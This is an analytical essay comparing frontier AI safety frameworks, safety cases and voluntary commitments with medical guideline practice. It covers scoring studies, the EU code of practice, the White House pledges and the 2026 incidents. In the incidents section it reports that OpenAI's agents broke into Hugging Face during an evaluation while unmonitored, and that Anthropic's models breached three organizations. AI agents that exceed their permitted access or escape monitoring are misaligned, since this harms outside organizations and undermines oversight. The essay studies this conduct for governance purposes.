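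The ceiling probably overstates what a company could easily reach. It takes the highest of 12 scores on each criterion, so any overly generous score raises it, and some of the best practices may not fit together in one company. Rankings also depend on the choice of criteria. Stelling and colleagues gave low marks to phrases like "may consider" and ranked Meta (21%) just above Google DeepMind (20%). AI Lab Watch, another rating project, scored Google DeepMind at 20% and Meta at 5% because it also counted what companies do outside their frameworks. SaferAI had helped G42, an Abu Dhabi company, write its framework, which came third with 24%. The researchers disclose this and publish the reasons for every score, but SaferAI's involvement is the kind of intellectual conflict that family doctors complained of in the cardiologists' guideline.

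The scores measure what companies write down, and a company may do less or more than that. xAI, for example, promised to share its test results and then released its Grok 4 model without the usual report. The study scored Anthropic's May 2025 policy, which the company rewrote in February 2026. The rewrite added risk reports and outside review but replaced a firm commitment with conditional ones, so it is hard to predict how the new version would score.

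Medical guidelines have also received low quality scores, as those on chest imaging for COVID-19 did, but doctors can often check the advice against the underlying studies. Nobody has similar data on whether companies with high-scoring safety frameworks have fewer accidents.

### What is a safety case?

Several developers and the UK AI Security Institute hope to settle some of these questions with safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers have written them since 1965, beginning in Britain's nuclear industry. Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems behave as people intend, adopted the idea for frontier models around 2024. They mainly argue that the model cannot do serious harm, that safeguards would prevent harm even if it tried, or that it is unlikely to try.

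Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), safety engineers at the University of York, dispute in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that alignment researchers' safety cases follow the same method as those in aviation or nuclear power. Their main objection is to the timing. Engineers in those industries begin the safety case when they start to design a system and revise it until they retire the system. Alignment researchers have mostly written theirs for release, when the model already exists. Feakins and colleagues give the example of aircraft engines, which are safe because of decisions engineers made throughout development, not merely because the test planes did not crash.

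The critics also have smaller complaints. Some alignment researchers want to turn safety cases into fixed standards, although engineers value them for their flexibility. One published example supports a claim with test results but leaves out the argument that should connect them. Another proposal would have reviewers read a "risk case" alongside the safety case, but Britain's Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them.

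Alignment researchers have some answers. One of the founding papers notes that its framework could be adapted to decisions about whether to continue training, and later work proposes a separate safety case for the first stage of training. Feakins and colleagues consider this inadequate because splitting the case hides how early decisions affect later ones. The engine comparison also understates a difference between the technologies. An engineer chooses what each part of an engine does, while a model's abilities emerge from training, and its developer often learns about them only by testing. A safety case for AI will therefore have to rely more on tests than one for an engine.

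On timing, however, recent events support the engineers' position. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 during an internal evaluation, before anyone had to decide about a release, so a safety case written for release would have come too late. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped, and that it now requires monitoring for its most capable training runs, which takes about 20% more computing power. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes work on safeguards "across all stages of the training process", which is close to what Feakins and colleagues ask for.

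Some critics doubt the safety case method itself. Greenblatt, an alignment researcher, argues that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence, because writing a case for safety can distort how they think about it. Safety engineers call this danger "paper safety", when a company writes the document to justify a decision it has already made. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case gathers evidence about risks from the start, and that his criticism applies to cases written only for release.

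Like the engineers, Anthropic now prefers argument to checklists. It dropped its earlier lists of required controls as too rigid, and its current policy requires a strong argument that the risk is contained. Anthropic concedes that one company's idea of a good risk assessment "may be very different from another's". A British nuclear operator has to convince a regulator that its safety case is good enough. Anthropic writes that third parties should eventually judge AI developers' arguments in the same way, but for now its chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy judge Anthropic's.

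## What do AI developers do when the guidance they receive diverges?

When outside guidance diverges, AI developers seem mostly to follow their own safety frameworks. They sign outside codes that fit what they already do or that make the law easier to satisfy, and they object to the rest. Nearly all the evidence for this comes from what the companies publish. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) note in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that studies scoring AI companies are all limited by how little outsiders can see of the companies' internal practices.

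Doctors have answered surveys about whose guidelines they trust. In the closest equivalent for AI that Wang and colleagues describe, MIT Technology Review asked the first seven companies that made a set of commitments to the White House how they had kept them. Six replied. Such answers show what a company is willing to tell a journalist, but not how a safety manager inside the company chooses between three documents that differ.

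### Who signed the European code

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is the best test of how developers treat outside guidance, because companies had to accept or refuse it in public. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and the safety chapter matters only to the few companies that make the most advanced models. The list in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* stood as follows in September 2026:

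| Response | Companies |
|---|---|
| Signed all three chapters | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and 13 others |
| Signed only the safety chapter | xAI |
| Not on the list | Meta, among others |

Meta refused to sign the EU's AI Code of Practice in July 2025. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, said that the code created legal uncertainty and went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (Kroet, 2025, *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*). Two weeks later xAI agreed to sign only the chapter on safety and security. It called the other parts "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and the copyright provisions an overreach (Shah, 2025, *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*). Google signed the whole code, but in *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice* it raised concerns about departures from EU copyright law, slower approvals and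 the exposure of trade secrets. Anthropic had the fewest reservations of the four, and wrote that the safety frameworks the code requires would "build upon" its own Responsible Scaling Policy.

A company that refuses to sign the code must still comply with the AI Act. A company that signs the whole code can prove compliance by following it, while xAI has to prove its compliance on transparency and copyright some other way, and Meta has to do so on everything the code covers. So the companies were choosing how to show compliance more than which rules to obey. Bertuzzi (2025, *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*) expected signatories to face less scrutiny and smaller fines, and reported that the US administration had accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

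The European code is therefore weaker evidence of how developers handle conflicting safety advice than the public argument suggests. The most specific complaints concerned copyright, and the company that rejected two chapters accepted the one on safety. The leading developers had already written frameworks much like those the safety chapter requires, so signing it required little change. The code would be a harder test if it required something that a large developer had publicly refused to do.

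Cohere comes closest to such a case. It signed the whole code, and the Commission expects makers of the most advanced models to address the loss of human control, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Cohere's own framework omits that risk as too immature to track. The two positions conflict only if one of Cohere's models is advanced enough to fall under the safety chapter. The company would then have to revise its framework or explain the omission to the EU's AI Office.

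Kroet (2025) reported about 26 early signatories in August 2025, and a year later the list was also a few names shorter. The Commission does not explain the difference.

Companies that sign several documents tend to present their own as the one that satisfies the others. On its transparency site, Anthropic calls its policy both an internal guidebook and "a model for industry-wide safety standards", and lists the related G7 and Seoul commitments beside it. OpenAI similarly set out how its safety work matched the EU code at the end of July 2026, two days before enforcement began (Daws, 2026, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*). Such a document can be accurate and still steer attention to the requirements the company already meets.

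### What happens to a framework when the law or a rival changes?

Political pressure clearly makes companies write frameworks. The 12 that Stelling and colleagues scored all came out after the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, where companies had promised to publish them. The effect of later laws on the content is less clear. Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments had weakened from one version to the next without a clear justification. They add that outsiders can't easily tell a sensible revision from a retreat unless the company publishes its changes and the reasons for them.

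When Anthropic agreed to sign the EU code in 2025, it cited a recent revision as an example of how its policy improves with experience. It said it had clarified which attackers its security standard was meant to stop because it now understood the threats better. The standard did not cover sophisticated insiders. Whether a reader sees the revision as a better definition or a narrower promise depends on whether they trust the company.

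Less than two months after California's SB 53 took effect, Anthropic dropped its unconditional commitment to hold back dangerous models. The timing fits the worry that fining developers for breaking their own safety frameworks encourages them to make vaguer promises. But Anthropic blamed competition, and the same revision added public risk reports and outside reviews, which give critics more to hold against it. One company's revision is not enough to separate the law's effect from that of competition.

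The evidence that companies respond to each other is a little stronger. In April 2025, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its safeguards in response to a rival's conduct. By December, Stelling and colleagues found several companies measuring risk relative to their competitors, and in February Anthropic rewrote its policy around what its competitors do. These companies face the same market, so they might have written similar clauses without copying anyone. Even so, the clauses have the effect Stelling and colleagues feared, because each company's exception gives the next company a reason to have one.

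On July 17, 2026, the EU's AI Office and the companies that signed the code discussed these exceptions, known as "marginal-risk" clauses. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026) reports the AI Office's position that companies should use them only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards. This conflicts with the companies' own reasoning. Anthropic's policy, for example, does not promise a delay when several companies are close together and at least one is careless, which is the normal state of the industry. If the AI Office holds to its position, it will eventually have to say how careless a rival must be before the circumstances count as exceptional.

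### Did companies keep their promises to the White House?

Wang and colleagues tried to measure conduct instead of wording. Between July 2023 and July 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on testing, sharing information, security and public trust. The researchers scored them as follows:

1. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each quoted from the original text.
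2. They collected what each company had published about its practices up to December 31, 2024, and ignored leaks and press reports.
3. Two of them separately scored all 480 pairs of company and indicator, and the whole team settled the disagreements.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%), Microsoft (73%), and Amazon and Meta (67% each). Apple, which had signed only five months before the cutoff, came last with 13%. The averages hide large differences between promises:

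| Promise | Result |
|---|---|
| Report what models can do | All 16 companies |
| Mark AI-made audio and images | 92% on average |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% on average |
| Protect model weights | 17% on average, with 11 companies at zero |
| Share non-public information with the government | 2 of 16 companies |

The 92% is inflated because half the companies made no audio or image models, and most of those passed automatically. The eight that did make them averaged 84%. For model weights, the paper gives 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. The higher figure must be a mistake, because three companies met two of the three indicators and 11 met none, so the other two met at most one each. That makes at most eight points out of 48, or 17%.

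A low score shows that a company published no proof, not that it broke a promise. Only one of the eight commitments required public reporting. A company that guards its weights well might not disclose how, and Wang and colleagues accept that full openness about security could weaken it. Still, at least one company met each of the indicators on weights, so the others could have disclosed more. The scoring is only moderately reliable, since the two researchers initially agreed on 75.6% of the pairs and would have agreed on about half by chance.

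Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of the largest developers, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for everyone else. I would treat this gap as only weak evidence that a shared body improves conduct, and Wang and colleagues don't draw that conclusion either. The six members were also six of the seven companies that signed first, and they are among the richest. The seventh, Inflection, was not a member and scored 37%. Membership itself helped a company earn one of the 30 points, for having a way to share information about risks, which could explain about three percentage points of the 33-point gap.

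Every company described what its models can do, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the market, since companies also sell their models this way. Companies did much less where a promise was expensive or invited outsiders to look for faults. Vague wording made it easier to do less, because a developer that can interpret a promise for itself will usually choose an interpretation it already satisfies. For instance, the commitments asked companies to protect children, and Meta earned the point for working with child-safety organizations even though the encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse.

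### The 2026 incidents as a test

In 2026, AI agents from several companies broke into other organizations' systems, which forced the developers to act on their guidance instead of writing about it. The best-documented cases involved OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July during an internal evaluation. Anthropic disclosed the same month that its models had breached three organizations during misconfigured evaluations, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

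Under its own framework, OpenAI rated its Astra model Critical for cyberattacks. *Path to Astra* describes how the company paused part of its training for two weeks and held its largest planned run for longer. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that Anthropic halted outside cyber evaluations and paused some riskier training for several weeks. Anthropic's policy has no threshold for hacking ability, so no written trigger for cyberattacks could have required these steps. The companies reached similar decisions even though OpenAI relied on a threshold and Anthropic largely on judgment, which suggests that the difference between their documents mattered less here than it appeared to.

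Meta also held back a model over safety and security concerns, but Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). Google's response is harder to compare because the best-known breaches were not its own. Each company that paused decided for itself what to stop and when to resume.

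The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on August 2, about three weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. On August 29 it sent its first formal requests for information, which Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (2026) describes as legally binding. One group of requests covered security, independent evaluation and the monitoring of models already on sale. The office can evaluate a model itself if the company's answers are insufficient, and it can fine a company for misleading answers.

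By November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information. According to a report relayed in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how each company had changed its safety practices in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. A comparison of the two responses would need to answer these questions, but the companies' replies are not public. Uuk also describes an open letter in which three campaign groups complain that the strictest duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and ask the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations.

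### Attempts to align the guidance

A crosswalk is a table that maps the requirements of one standard onto those of another. NIST has published crosswalks between its AI Risk Management Framework and ISO/IEC 42001, and between the framework and guidance from Japan and Singapore. A company that has documented its risk management for one standard can reuse much of the paperwork for another. But a crosswalk can only match what both documents contain. Neither NIST's framework nor the ISO standard sets a threshold for dangerous abilities, so mapping one onto the other does not resolve the hardest disagreements.

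Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The forum resembles a medical specialty society whose members are all also manufacturers. It has published technical reports on how to write and apply safety frameworks, and it has set up a channel for members to share information about risks. Anthropic credits such groups with establishing common practices, but members still define the threshold for automated research differently, and Meta and Google made opposite decisions about the EU code.

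The American, British and Singaporean safety institutes ran a first joint test in November 2024, on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B model, and later exercises brought in more countries and tests of AI agents. The institutes have mainly learned how to run the same test in different places, which is necessary because two institutes that measure a model differently will disagree about it even if they share a threshold. But the exercises have not yet given developers a common pass mark.

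The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have not finished their standards for the AI Act. Partly because the standards were late, the EU has postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. Until standards for the most advanced models exist, the code of practice serves in their place.

A single federal AI law is still only a proposal in the United States. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have both asked for government rules, and the White House accord of September 2026 states that it may "make sense to codify these steps". The dispute over whether a federal law should override state laws is unresolved. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, partly because of concerns about AI and data centers, but President Trump still prefers light regulation.

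Meanwhile companies have put their names to new voluntary texts at a remarkable rate. They signed three in about ten weeks:

| Text | Companies | Main promises |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord (September 2026) | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI | Internal controls, a team to check them, an external auditor and an independent board committee |
| Paris Call (November 2026) | Seven, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI | Independent evaluations, disclosure of known risks and ways to interrupt a model |
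| Dumfries House Principles (December 2026) | At least five, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI | Ten principles for "human-centred" development |

The accord has made the most progress. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (2026) notes that the accord doesn't specify who will choose the external auditors or what standards they will apply. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies and the administration agreed on December 3 that each company would hire an auditor by December 31 and have minimum internal standards in place by January 31, 2027. Since the companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, the auditors may end up checking them against rules the companies wrote together.

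The Paris Call came out of a meeting that President Emmanuel Macron convened. Its evaluations should cover malicious use and loss of control, and non-sensitive results should go into a public directory, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). Macron's office announced no timetable and no penalties. Japan's prime minister stressed that states could take different approaches to monitoring models, so even the governments present did not commit to one method. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the text is too weak. The Dumfries House Principles grew out of a meeting with King Charles III, and a British foundation drafted them, according to LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*.

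Anthropic and OpenAI signed all three, which is easy because a company can accept several voluntary texts without reconciling them. Wang and colleagues recommended that commitments name a precise goal, suit the kind of company that makes them, and let the public check the result. The accord's deadlines are precise, and the Paris Call's public directory of test results could allow some outside checking if companies submit their results.

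The pledges on embedded evaluators go furthest toward outside checking. After Anthropic made its commitment in September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it, as ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). In this case, a rival's move raised a standard instead of lowering it. It is not yet clear what happens when an embedded evaluator objects to a release and the company disagrees.

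### One standard or many?

The argument for a single standard is that divergence lets each developer follow the weakest rule that applies to it. A company can sign one chapter of a code, write itself an exception for when rivals are careless, and release in the United States with no outside testing. Stelling and colleagues' warning about collective weakening also applies between countries, because a government that fears losing its AI companies has a reason to ask less of them. The public, which did not choose these rules, bears much of the risk.

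This argument is only partly right about what developers have done. Most of the leading ones signed the EU code, probably the most demanding of the outside documents, though signing was voluntary. They keep their freedom through conditional wording in their own frameworks and by choosing how to read vague promises. They rarely seem to seek out whichever outside body gives the most lenient advice. A common standard would change little if it addressed neither practice, and a strict, precisely worded American law might do more than a vaguely worded international code.

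The opposing argument is that nobody yet knows which practices work, so an early standard could lock in the wrong ones. Bengio and colleagues write that it is often uncertain how well current safeguards prevent harm. Password expiry was standard for over 25 years before anyone measured how little it achieved. Anthropic made a similar argument when it signed the EU code, writing that the industry was "still developing best practices" and that rules should be able to change. Developers benefit from flexible rules, so they are not neutral, but they are right that the evidence is unsettled.

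Letting companies take different approaches is informative only if someone compares the results. Researchers could compare the records of doctors who followed different advice on blood-thinning drugs. AI developers use different safeguards and report their failures in different ways, or not at all, so researchers learn little from the differences between them. Wang and colleagues found almost no evidence on whether voluntary or mandatory approaches work better.

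These two arguments conflict less than they seem to, because they apply to different things. The danger of locking in a bad practice is greatest for methods, such as which safeguard to use or how to test for a dangerous ability, and small for definitions and reporting. If the EU and California agreed on what counts as a serious incident and when a company must report it, developers would lose no useful freedom, and regulators could count the same events. Common rules on outside access to models would have similar advantages, but they would need to address Google's concern about trade secrets. The case for one safety threshold that binds everyone is much weaker until someone shows that crossing it predicts harm.

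### How far does the comparison with medicine hold?

AI developers respond to conflicting guidance in some of the same ways doctors do. Doctors tend to follow their own specialty's guideline, and developers trust the document that their own staff wrote. Both also follow defaults. A busy doctor uses the mammogram schedule in the electronic record's reminder, and the EU code has become the default way to prove compliance because every other way takes more work. Laws have also given guidance more force in both fields. Congress tied insurance coverage to the USPSTF's grades, and the EU and California have tied legal duties to safety frameworks.

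The legal parallel is loose, however. American insurers have to follow grades that an outside panel awards, while California holds a developer to a framework that the developer wrote. The nearest medical equivalent would be a hospital that wrote its own guideline, judged whether it had followed it, and could change it after an accident. Medical panels worry about members who have a stake in the advice, and a developer has a very large stake in its own framework, which sets out when it may sell its product.

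The difference in evidence is greater still. In the dispute over blood pressure, both sides could point to a randomized trial that counted deaths. The best AI measurements are closer to what the USPSTF calls an intermediate outcome. Bengio and colleagues report, for example, that attackers who get ten tries can still get harmful instructions past a model's defenses about half the time. That figure is useful, but it doesn't measure how many people would be harmed as a result, or how much a given framework reduces that number. Medical panels that disagree after reading the same trials often differ in values, while developers who disagree about a threshold may simply be making different guesses.

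Medical panels are also slow, but medicine can tolerate this because the human body does not change between meetings. The USPSTF took eight years to revise its 2016 advice on mammograms. Anthropic, by contrast, issued nine versions of its policy in less time than the SPRINT trial followed its participants. A three-year trial of a safeguard would produce results for models that nobody used any more. Bengio and colleagues attribute part of the gap in evidence to the pace of AI development, which leaves little time to test safeguards under realistic conditions.

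For close calls, medicine uses shared decision-making, in which a patient hears both sides and chooses for herself. AI safety has no counterpart, since the people whose systems an AI agent might attack have no such conversation with its developer. But only about a dozen companies have frontier safety frameworks, compared with hundreds of thousands of American doctors, so the AI Office can write to each company and demand an answer, as it did in August. No medical guideline body has ever been able to ask every doctor what they did with its advice.
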